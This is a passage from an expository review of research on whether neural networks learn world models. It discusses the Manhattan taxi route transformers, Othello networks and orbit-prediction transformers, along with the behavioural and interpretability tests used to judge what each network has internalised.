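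Kumar and colleagues call that kind of duplication a fractured representation. Each of their two skull-drawing networks takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. In an evolved network, such as the one that built the skull from reusable components, one neuron may produce a pattern that is symmetrical about the centre, and neurons added later can inherit the symmetry. When the researchers varied individual connection strengths, the evolved networks were much better at changing one underlying feature of a picture while preserving its other regularities. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations agree on all observed data but disagree under intervention.

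Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do the most damage where training examples are sparse. If a language model had learned arithmetic separately for calculus and for physics, a better method learned in one subject would not carry over to the other. No one seems to have tested this directly in a language model yet. The comparison with the skull network is also loose, because that network was conventionally trained to reproduce a single fixed picture, while a language model has to predict text on almost every subject.

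This kind of variety may matter a great deal. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to complete patterns of arbitrary symbols. After seeing an example of the form A B B, a network had to complete a new pair in the same way. The researchers then changed the network's activations to represent the pattern A B A and counted how often its answer changed to match. A high rate means that the network represents the pattern separately from the symbols that fill it.

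When any symbol could fill either role, the rate was 98%. It fell to nearly zero when each symbol had always played the same role in training, although the networks still scored close to 100% on new examples of the familiar kind. When the symbols traded roles, networks trained on this restricted data failed with a vocabulary of 100 symbols but succeeded with much larger vocabularies. In a task that paired names with attributes, the rate fell less, from 100% to 44%. Networks without attention, the component that lets a transformer use information from earlier words, also developed the separate representation, so it doesn't depend on the transformer design.

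The skull network had none of this variety, so language models may be less fractured than it is. But ordinary text contains some combinations far more often than others. In sentences about chefs cooking meals, the chef is almost always the one cooking, so training does little to make a model learn those roles separately from the words.

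## The Manhattan taxi model, judged by its routes and by its internals

A network can do well on familiar routes despite gaps in what it has learned about a city, just as it can do well on familiar sentences without fully learning roles. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. The networks almost always chose legal turns but did much worse in unfamiliar conditions, and the researchers concluded in 2024 that none had recovered the street map. In September 2026, another group found an accurate map in the best network's activations.

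### Testing a world by its continuations

Vafa and colleagues consider worlds that form a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state for each state and move. In a taxi ride, the state is the current intersection and the destination, and each move is one of eight compass directions. A move is illegal if no street leaves the intersection in that direction. A network recovers the automaton if, after any legal sequence of moves, it can produce every legal continuation and no illegal ones.

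A network that always predicted exactly the legal next moves would meet this condition, so it is tempting to treat a score of 99% on next moves as near recovery. A variant of Connect-4 shows why that is a mistake. The board has seven columns, each with room for n discs. Two players take turns dropping a disc into any column that isn't full, and they continue until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is therefore just the number of discs in each column. Now take a model that ignores the game so far and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. It can go wrong only when a column is full. If n = 1,000, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of boards with no full column is

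(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

A model with no information about the board therefore chooses a legal move in over 99% of states.

Longer sequences can reveal differences between states that single moves do not. Suppose column 3 has room for two more discs on one Connect Four board and for five on another. Any single move is legal on both boards, but dropping three discs in a row into column 3 is legal only on the second. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the late 1950s, guarantees that for any two different states, some sequence is legal from one but not the other, as long as the automaton has no duplicate states.

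The compression test uses two routes that lead to the same state. The state alone determines which moves are legal next, so a network that has recovered the automaton must allow the same continuations after both routes. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after one route, then check whether every move in them also has a probability above 0.01 after the other. The pair fails if any move falls below that threshold.

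The distinction test takes routes to two different states and finds continuations that are legal from only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also allows from that state only. Precision is the share of the distinctions the network draws that are real. Because the Connect-4 model that ignores the board treats all boards alike, it gets a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of zero.

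### Legal turns and an impossible map

The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, with each direction of travel counted separately. Each training example lists a start, a destination, the turns between them and a stop marker. The first of three datasets gives the shortest path for each of 2.9 million trips based on real taxi rides from 2014. The second has 31 million shortest paths computed after adding random traffic delays to the streets. The third has 91 million random walks, each with its endpoint listed as the destination.

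Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on each dataset. The last two columns of the table show how many routes remained valid when they replaced some of the transformer's turns with random legal ones that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | 1% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
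| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

When the shortest-path network navigated between pairs of intersections that it had not seen together in training, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But when the researchers replaced one turn in ten, only 8% of its routes remained valid. A detour requires only a new sequence of existing streets, so a compositional map should handle it. The random-walk network handled detours much better, although its success fell to 51% when the researchers replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

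The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied. They started with the true intersections and added a real street whenever a route followed one. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, they added a made-up street to a nearby intersection, choosing the street that fit the most later turns. The random-walk network's map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers above other streets. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes, altering as many routes as the network had got wrong. The map drawn from these routes looked much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random slips in writing down turns.

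But the procedure treats every illegal turn as evidence of a false street in the network's map. A network with the right map could still make an illegal turn if it briefly confused one intersection with another where that turn is legal. The procedure would record this as a new street too.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Othello-GPT's two versions differ more on these tests than on next-move prediction. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, and nearly all its games stayed legal despite detours. The version trained on tournament games scored 0.00 and 0.27, and only about one in twenty of its games stayed legal with 10% detours.

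Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating plans allowed by the clues so far. GPT-4, a leading model in 2024, solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the full arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21. Compression scores across the eight models ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

These scores are hard to interpret, because a model fails a pair of clue lists if it gives different verdicts after the two lists on any of five further statements. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. It gives the same verdict after both lists with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and does so for all five statements with probability 0.82⁵, or about 0.37. A model that usually tracks the puzzle could therefore get a low score, and these results provide little evidence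 about current models.

### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction representing that intersection. At layer 18, they could identify the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was nearest to the current activation. On held-out rides, this identified the correct intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

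To test whether the network uses these directions, they edited its position. They placed the taxi at an intersection X, one move from its goal, and chose another intersection T from which a different move leads to the goal. They then changed the activations at layer 11:

z ← z + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

where u_T and u_X are the directions for the two intersections. The edit succeeds if the network now chooses the move that would reach the goal from T. For 94% of the intersections they could test, it succeeded in more than half the scenes. On average, the probability of the right move rose from 10% to 57%. In a smaller set of scenes, editing towards random intersections succeeded only 8% of the time.

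A street map has to show where each street leads, as well as which moves are legal at each place. To test whether the network represents this, Beckmann and colleagues fitted one linear probe per compass direction to predict the next intersection. At intersections left out of the fitting, the probes picked the correct next intersection from 4,516 options in 89% of cases. In a test without probes, the researchers inserted the activation direction for one intersection into averaged activations, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. For 77% of streets, it was the correct neighbour's. The network had seen these streets in training, so the results don't show that it can work out new ones. But it seems to store the streets in a regular form, since one linear rule for "north" also works at intersections left out of the fitting.

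The network also keeps a running estimate of where the taxi is. When the researchers erased position information from earlier points in rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Restoring that information for the last six points brought accuracy back to 91.7%. By contrast, Tang and colleagues found that language models given text about boxes seemed to gather the relevant facts only when they reached the question.

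A separate "goal compass" represents the direction of the destination as an angle. When the researchers set the angle, the taxi headed in that direction with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, over 99% of moves remained legal, but the share of rides reaching a goal 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

These results suggest that the network represents the current intersection, which determines the legal moves, separately from the direction of the goal, which helps it choose among them. It can reuse these two parts instead of learning separately what to do in each of the roughly 21 million combinations of 4,580 intersections and as many destinations.

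### How overlapping places lead to illegal turns

The network takes illegal turns even though it has a good map. Beckmann and colleagues attribute this to superposition, the overlap between directions that represent different features. Ninety percent of the variation among the 4,516 intersection directions fits into 244 of the activations' 1,600 dimensions, so activity for one intersection also partly activates others.

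Let s be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, and let θ be the angle between its direction and that of a wrong one. The wrong intersection's reading contains s cos θ from the overlap, plus whatever noise points its way. It becomes the stronger of the two only if that noise exceeds

s(1 − cos θ)

In a typical harmless mix-up, the signal s was about 360 and cos θ was 0.65, so the noise had to exceed 126. In the most severe failures, s fell to about 171, and the wrong intersection was nearly unrelated to the true one (cos θ = 0.08), so the noise had to exceed only 157. If s had stayed at 360, the noise would have had to exceed 331.

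Most mix-ups are harmless because the network tends to represent intersections that have the same legal moves with similar directions, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is usually legal at the right one too. Beckmann and colleagues call this "affordance packing", after the term for actions that a place makes possible. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups with identical legal moves and found that 91% of the intersections had directions closest to their own group's average. After a harmless mix-up, the record of recent positions can help the network find its place again.

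The conditions that weaken the signal are rare in training. The rides used to reconstruct the map had a median distance of 32 moves from start to destination, compared with 9 for training rides. The network also reproduces the wandering routes in its training data, so it may still be far from the destination after 60 moves. Only 0.1% of positions in training rides have at least 60 moves taken and 20 to go. This situation accounts for 5.4% of positions in the longer rides, but 57% of the rides that end in an illegal turn.

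The researchers sorted the illegal turns into four main types. They then removed the noise from the part of the activations that represents position, keeping the signal for the true intersection, and measured how much the probability of illegal turns fell.

| Type of failure | Share of illegal turns | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| A similar intersection has the strongest signal | 25% | 80% |
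| The true intersection is strongest, but others still promote illegal turns | 24% | 90% |
| An unrelated intersection has the strongest signal | 29% | 63% |
| Late in a long ride, a signal to give up appears alongside heavy noise | 16% | 74% |

The researchers also tried adding the correct intersection's direction after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on the detour test with the least likely turns rose from 63% to 72%. This is good evidence that the rest of the network can use a clear position signal. However, the network could not make this repair alone, because the researchers had to supply the correct position, and more than a quarter of those detour rides still failed.

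### What a low compression score means

Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection, and after each route they could read the correct intersection from the random-walk network's activations. This was true even for the 94 pairs that failed the compression test, although the network's score of 0.50 on that test seems to mean that it often fails to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent.

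They then took pairs of 12-move routes to 60 intersections and changed only the destination. If the network had confused where the routes ended, its score should have been low even for nearby goals.

| Moves from the shared intersection to the goal | Illegal turns per 1,000 | Compression score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 12–20 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 31–45 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
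| 61–99 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Distant goals require longer continuations, which give the network more chances to lose its place. The scoring rule magnifies the effect. Thirty continuations of 80 moves contain 2,400 moves, and if each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, only 9% of pairs would pass. (Real errors cluster, so actual scores fall more slowly.)

The compression score also depends heavily on the probability threshold. In Vafa and colleagues' checks, the random-walk network scored 0.16 with a threshold of 0.1, 0.46 with 0.01, and 0.79 with 0.0001, where its distinction recall was still 0.97. When they lowered the threshold to one in a million, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. They rightly concluded that no threshold makes the network look like the true map, but the results at 0.0001 suggest much less incoherence than the headline score does.

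A high compression score can also be misleading. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through training and found a score of 0.40 after 200 updates, when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets. The test compares two routes to the same intersection, and the network gave the same wrong continuations after both.

Still, the compression test detects a real fault. Two routes to the same state should lead to the same predictions, but in this network they often don't, particularly for distant goals. Even when the same intersection can be read from the activations after both routes, the rest of the activations can differ, and some of those differences evidently affect later moves. So the network doesn't behave like the automaton, but its low score is not evidence that its street map is wrong.

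### How the training routes shape the map

The defence covers only the networks trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same tests to the other two taxi networks and to two smaller random-walk networks from a later study. In the table, "places" is the share of intersections that they could identify at least 90% of the time, and "streets" is the accuracy of the probes for the next intersection. The detours use the least likely legal turns.

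| Network | Places | Streets | Rides with no illegal turn | Detour success | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.101 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 0.054 |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.524 |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.523 |
| Random walks, small, with state prediction | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% | 0.556 |

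The amount of data doesn't explain the gap. The network trained on shortest paths with traffic has the same design as the large random-walk network and processed nearly twice as many tokens, counting repeats. The kind of route seems to matter more, because data made up only of best routes doesn't include what happens after a wrong turn.

The shortest-path network does contain information about the taxi's position, despite the low figures for places. In a separate experiment, a trained probe read the position correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaging method. But when Beckmann and colleagues left some intersections out of the fitting, probes identified the current position at those intersections only 50% of the time, compared with over 99% in the random-walk networks. The shortest-path network appears to hold the information in a less regular form, which is consistent with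 its poor results on detours.

Some of its low distinction recall may come from the training task, though. A network trained on shortest paths should give almost no probability to a legal turn that never lies on one, even if the network has a perfect map. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) makes the same point about chess, where training a model to predict good players' moves doesn't teach it to tell illegal moves from bad ones.

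Changing the training objective has helped only a little with shortest paths. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the same routes to predict up to eight tokens ahead. In some cases, they added terms to the objective that tie these predictions to the network's later activations. Over 99% of the routes the networks generated were valid, but compression scores stayed between 0.11 and 0.14 and distinction recall near 0.2.

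Networks trained on random walks could still be improved. The smaller networks in the table come from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). One of these was trained to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next token, which directly rewards a consistent rule for updating the state. When random detours replaced 75% of turns, 95% of its routes were valid, compared with 85% for the same network trained only to predict tokens. Teoh and colleagues also found that performance had not levelled off after one pass through the data. The original random-walk network had only one pass, while theirs had six, so some of the original network's failures may reflect too little training.

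A smaller experiment supports the idea that exploration matters. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on a million four-by-four grids whose squares were randomly renamed for each grid, so that no network could memorise one fixed map. A network trained on random walks developed something like map coordinates by the middle layers. Erasing its record of past directions at layer 8 didn't affect its ability to complete loops. It also predicted legal steps 98.3% of the time on five-by-five grids. Networks trained to produce shortest paths kept relying on the record of directions in every layer. One of them, which had also been trained on walks that visited each square once, solved only 3.6% of edge-to-edge routes on the larger grid. The networks differed in their task as well as their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the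 effect of exploration.

In chess, training on purposeful games can work better than training on random ones. Balogh and Jelasity trained networks on one kind or the other and had them play against an opponent that chose random legal moves. A network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games, compared with 15% for one trained on 8 million games played by a strong chess engine and 11% for one trained on 16 million human games. One possible explanation is that performance depends on how many kinds of situation the data cover. Large collections of purposeful chess games vary a great deal, while the shortest-path data contain just one route for each pair of intersections.

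The order in which networks learn also affects what we can infer from their legal moves. After 3,000 training updates to a small network, Beckmann and colleagues could read the full set of legal moves from it for 98% of intersections but could reliably identify only 22% of the intersections. The network first grouped places by their legal moves, then learned to distinguish the places within each group. In this network, the grouping coexists with an accurate map and limits the errors when the network loses track of its location, although a later transfer study by Vafa's group treats such grouping as a flaw.

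### What routes and internals can each establish

A single illegal move proves that a network's behaviour doesn't match the rules, and testers can find one without looking inside the network. Balogh and Jelasity built their chess test on this fact, partly to avoid choosing a probability threshold. Their opponent always plays legal moves but chooses the one most likely to draw an illegal reply. The network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent, compared with 17% when it in effect played against itself. None of the 24 networks they tested was fully reliable.

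Finding no errors in the model's routes proves much less than finding one, and an error doesn't show what caused it. The model could make an illegal turn in Manhattan because its internal map is missing a street, because it has lost track of its position, or because of an unlucky random choice. Beckmann and colleagues could tell these causes apart only by examining the model's activations.

A model's behaviour can still show how serious its mistake about the state is. A chessboard with one king missing matches the true board on over 98% of its squares but isn't a usable position. So in *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write down the position after a series of moves, then scored that position by the four-move sequences it allowed. The average score fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves to 0.015 after 50, although the model's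 next move was nearly always legal.

Evidence from a network's internals also needs checking. The original probes found the current intersection at least 91% of the time in all three taxi networks, including the two whose performance fell sharply when detours were added. Editing the internals is more informative than probing them, but the results don't carry over from one network to another. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the board positions their probes read had no causal role in most of their chess networks. One sign was that an opponent choosing moves to confuse the probe caused fewer illegal replies than one choosing at random (54% of games compared with 67%, for the network trained on 10 million random games). This test is less direct than editing the board representation, as researchers did with Othello-GPT, because a move that confuses the probe may not lead to an illegal reply.

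A network that uses a faithful map may still produce unreliable routes. Position edits worked for 94% of intersections in the large random-walk network, compared with 87% and 89% in the two smaller ones. But on long rides, the strongest signal was for a wrong intersection 1.5% of the time in the large network, compared with 0.6% and 0.2% in the smaller ones.

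## Whether a model that predicts orbits has learned gravity

All the tests on the Manhattan networks involve taxi routes, which the networks had learned to produce. A faithful model of a world should also help with tasks outside its training. Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict orbits accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity. Vafa (2025) points out in a thread on X that Newton didn't add much for someone who only cares about orbits, but the same law also covers pendulums, cannonballs and rockets.

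Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, apply this standard to neural networks. They trained a network to predict orbits, then checked whether what it had learned helped it work out forces.

### Two scores for learning from a few labels

Many rules can fit a handful of examples, and a network's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to learn from them. Vafa and colleagues measure this with their inductive bias probe, which uses the network's answers rather than its activations. They create many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the true state of the world. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task by continuing its training on examples from that task. Then they compare the copies' answers on other inputs.

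Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and can step right, step left or stay. "Right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to position 3, while "right" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2. In each task, a coin toss gives every position a label of 0 or 1. Four copies of a network, each fine-tuned on a different task, might label the sequences like this:

| Task | Right, right (position 3) | Right, stay, right (position 3) | Right (position 2) | Right, stay (position 2) |
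|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sequences that lead to the same position get the same label in 6 of 8 comparisons, so the raw score for respecting the state is 0.75. The raw score for distinguishing states is 0.5, because sequences that lead to different positions get different labels in 8 of 16 comparisons. Even a perfect learner would average 0.5 on this second score, because two coin tosses agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores to run from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). This example would then get 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 for respecting the state and 2 × 0.5 = 1 for distinguishing states.

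A network that gives every input the same label respects the state perfectly but can't distinguish one state from another. If a network instead treats every sequence as unrelated to every other, it distinguishes all the states but doesn't respect them, because it treats sequences that lead to the same state differently. The two scores therefore complement each other, much as compression and distinction do in the taxi tests.

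### Lines and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues ran this test on lines with two to five positions. All the networks did well on the shortest line and worse on longer ones. With five positions, an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a running summary from step to step, scored 0.78 for respecting the state and 0.92 for distinguishing states. A transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top predicted move was always legal. The transformer probably scored lower because, as Teoh and colleagues suggest, transformers can look back at earlier steps, so nothing in their design pushes them to condense the past into a compact state.

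For Othello, the researchers used positions from the first ten moves of a game. They also fine-tuned the networks on more natural questions about the board, such as whether black or white has more discs. The table includes Mamba-2, a recent design that also keeps a running summary.

| Network | Respects state | Distinguishes states | Accuracy on which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent, untrained | 0.23 | 0.99 | 75.5% |
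| Simple recurrent, trained on Othello | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2% |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2, trained on Othello | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0% |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the trained networks make little use of the board when they learn new tasks. The results in the last column don't fit that conclusion well. Training on Othello moves improved the transformer's accuracy by 20 percentage points, even though it lowered the transformer's score for distinguishing boards.

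The paper also reports that networks with better scores transfer better. It combines the two scores into a ratio and gives correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between that ratio and transfer, but leaves out their signs. Recalculating the ratio from the published scores gives a correlation of −0.48 with accuracy on the disc question, so networks with better ratios tended to transfer worse. The untrained recurrent network has by far the most extreme ratio, but the correlation remains negative without it.

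The coin tosses may be part of the problem, because they give unrelated labels to two boards that differ by a single disc. A network that represents a board as 64 recombinable squares would tend to give such boards the same label, and would lose points for failing to distinguish them. The same tendency is useful for counting discs. A more general version of the test accounts for this tendency by restricting the tasks to simple functions of the state, but the Othello version doesn't.

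The score for respecting the state is harder to explain away. Two orders of play that lead to the same board should get the same label, however many examples the network is given. But the trained transformer's score fell from 0.86 to 0.58 as that number rose from 10 to 500, so it evidently relies on something about the order of moves as well as the board.

### States with the same legal moves

If the networks don't extrapolate from the full board, they may be using a coarser version of it. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group together boards with the same legal moves, since training rewards them for predicting those moves. To check, the researchers split the score for distinguishing states into two parts. The trained transformer scored 0.63 on boards with different legal moves and 0.46 on different boards with the same legal moves. All five designs they tested scored higher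 on the first part, both in Othello and on the line. When they fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, its incorrect boards often had exactly the right legal moves.

Simple confusion between neighbouring positions could also explain the gap in the result for the line. The middle three of the five positions allow the same moves, but they are also close together. Pairs with the same moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs with different moves are 2.3 steps apart. In Othello too, a board with a few wrong discs will often have the right legal moves by luck, so it would help to know how often random errors leave the legal moves unchanged.

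A network that groups states in this way may still distinguish between them, as the random-walk taxi network did with its intersections. Fine-tuning such a network on a hundred labels could easily lead it to apply one intersection's label to others that it represents similarly. The transfer test would then indicate that the network had merged those intersections, even though its map was intact.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

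Vafa and colleagues trained their orbit network, a transformer with 109 million parameters, on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had one star and up to ten planets that didn't affect one another. The simulation recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins spanning 100 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

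On new systems, the network's predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. Planets usually move little between observations, so a high R² is easy to get. According to the paper's baselines, guessing that every planet stays where it is would give an R² of about 0.998, measured against each planet's average position. But the network was also accurate 100 steps ahead, where its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from guessing that the planets don't move.

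In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' relative positions, relative velocities and masses. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were weighted sums of these quantities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each of the solar system's eight planets, using 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions were poor. For comparison, they built an "oracle", a simple method that receives the true state and copies the forces from the two most similar labelled states. The oracle's predictions were accurate, so the examples contained enough information for a learner that knew the state.

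Finally, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used software to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The software found a different false law for each of five samples of systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five didn't mention distance at all. From the oracle's predictions, the software recovered Newton's law every time.

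All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one population of systems. The software probably found different formulas because the network's predictions followed no simple formula, so the software fitted the noise in each sample. Vafa and colleagues say that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The network still failed to learn Newton's law, but the different formulas aren't evidence that it switches between laws.

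The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle receives the masses directly. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so the network could learn it only from the two labelled forces it had seen for each test orbit. But this can't explain all the errors. In another experiment, the two bodies had comparable masses, so their movements revealed both, yet the software's formula still wrongly made the force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

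The researchers also gave three leading language models of mid-2025 a planet's positions and ten force strengths, without saying that the strengths were forces. The models predicted the remaining strengths poorly. Far stronger models have since replaced them, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

The errors in direction are the most revealing. The force on a planet always points towards its star, so a network could get every direction right from the planet's position alone, without having learned gravity. Errors in direction therefore suggest that the network did not use the positions reliably.

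### Neighbouring bins and continuous coordinates

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found this kind of problem in the released orbit network. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so it has to learn from data which bins are next to each other. A linear function of the learned lists recovered the true coordinate with an R² of only 0.86. In the space of these lists, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

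To see what affects the quality of the map, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on simple waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies this error by 2.5, and offsetting that increase takes about 2.2 times as much data. At 7,000 bins, adding data eventually stopped helping much, but cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a lot.

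The bins also make the effect of gravity hard for a network to detect from a few neighbouring weekly positions. From one week to the next, the Sun's pull moves the Earth about 0.015 AU away from where it would be if it had repeated its previous step, which is close to the width of one bin (0.014 AU). A network therefore does better by fitting a curve through many positions.

Liu and colleagues instead gave networks the coordinates as continuous values. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. In their reply, Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions. Adding random noise to the positions during training helped the network handle such errors. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates outperformed the best choice of bins for every amount of training data tested.

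What these networks represented depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force only roughly (about 0.9). With two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse roughly. Results for networks given intermediate numbers fell in between.

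The networks that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits better than those that calculated forces. Liu and colleagues explain that a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. Selecting a network for accurate prediction would therefore favour a Keplerian model over a Newtonian one here.

### Which structure the data call for

An ellipse is also a kind of structure, because a few numbers determine a planet's whole path and the same rule works for orbits that the network has never seen. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the reply, Liu argues that "world models are not unique" and compares the networks to people, who can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations.

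In these simulations, planets don't attract one another and stars never change mass, so ellipses describe every orbit and the training data doesn't favor Newton's law over a rule for continuing ellipses. The two would make different predictions only in a new situation. For example, if a star suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit around it would be moving at exactly escape speed and would never return. Newton's law predicts this once the star's mass is updated, while a network that continues the ellipse would predict another orbit.

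It is therefore unreasonable to expect a model to learn Newton's law from orbits alone, although one might reasonably want a system meant for new problems in physics to learn it. Liu suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where fitting a simple curve fails. Liu also suggests restricting some parts of a transformer to the recent past, while others use the longer history needed for tasks such as generating video.

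Vafa and colleagues' findings show that their network had not learned a Newtonian state in a form it could easily reuse, but not that it had learned only a statistical summary. There is also no direct evidence for the claim in Liu's post that it learned Kepler's ellipses. The evidence for ellipses comes from Liu and colleagues' own networks, which took continuous coordinates as input. Their analysis of the original network found mainly that it represented space poorly. Researchers could test whether the original network learned ellipses by repeating the transfer test on it with tasks that depend on the ellipse's size, shape and orientation.

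### Whether reading out a force answers the transfer test

A linear probe with an R² of 0.999 makes it likely that the two-position network could learn to report forces from a few examples. But some of that score may come free with the task. Over a short time step Δt, the acceleration, or force per unit of mass, is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

This formula is a weighted sum of the positions the network receives and the one it must predict. On a circular orbit of radius 1 in Liu and colleagues' units, with a time step of 0.2, three successive x-coordinates might be 0.98007, 1 and 0.98007. The formula gives an acceleration of about −0.997, close to the true value of −1. A probe could therefore find a good estimate of the force in any network that stores the positions it receives and its own prediction. The formula becomes inaccurate on very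 elongated orbits, where the planet speeds past the star, and it doesn't directly give the force's strength, so it probably can't explain the whole result. Fitting the same probe to the positions and predictions alone would show how much it explains.

The reply also simplifies the world in a way that affects transfer. All its stars pull equally strongly, whereas the original stars ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass. Two positions aren't enough to determine a star's mass, because planets around a heavy star and a light one can pass through the same two positions and then move to different places. A network restricted to two positions works only because the mass never varies. It doesn't need to represent mass separately, and it would also make wrong predictions for the star that lost half its mass.

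*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of the transfer test on networks of about the same size as the original, again with coordinates in bins. The networks were fine-tuned on 25 forces per orbit, then scored on how well the predicted force directions matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A network trained only to predict positions averaged 0.34. Adding forces to its original training lowered the average to 0.28. The best variant reached 0.54. It measured positions relative to the star and was also trained on how its representation of each planet should change over time.

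These scores are low. On one orbit that the researchers examined separately, an arrow that always pointed the same way would have scored 0.39. The 0.54 comes from a single training run, and the test stars were about a hundred times heavier than any in training, which made the task harder.

More accurate forecasts didn't lead to more accurate forces either. Teaching a network to track angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit, cut its average forecast error from 1.08 to 0.14 AU². In a larger comparison with five training runs of each kind, the force-direction scores were 0.289 with this training and 0.294 without it.

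Christou and colleagues did not test Liu and colleagues' continuous networks, and Liu and colleagues did no fine-tuning. Settling their dispute with Vafa and colleagues would require training a network with continuous coordinates on stars of different masses, fine-tuning it on a few forces, and testing it on a star whose mass was absent from all its training data.

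## Tests of recombining known parts in new ways

Testing a network on a star of unfamiliar mass shows whether it can extend what it learned about orbits. Language tests can isolate the narrower ability to recombine known parts, because they can combine familiar words in new ways. The reasoning behind these language tests comes from an argument about human thought.

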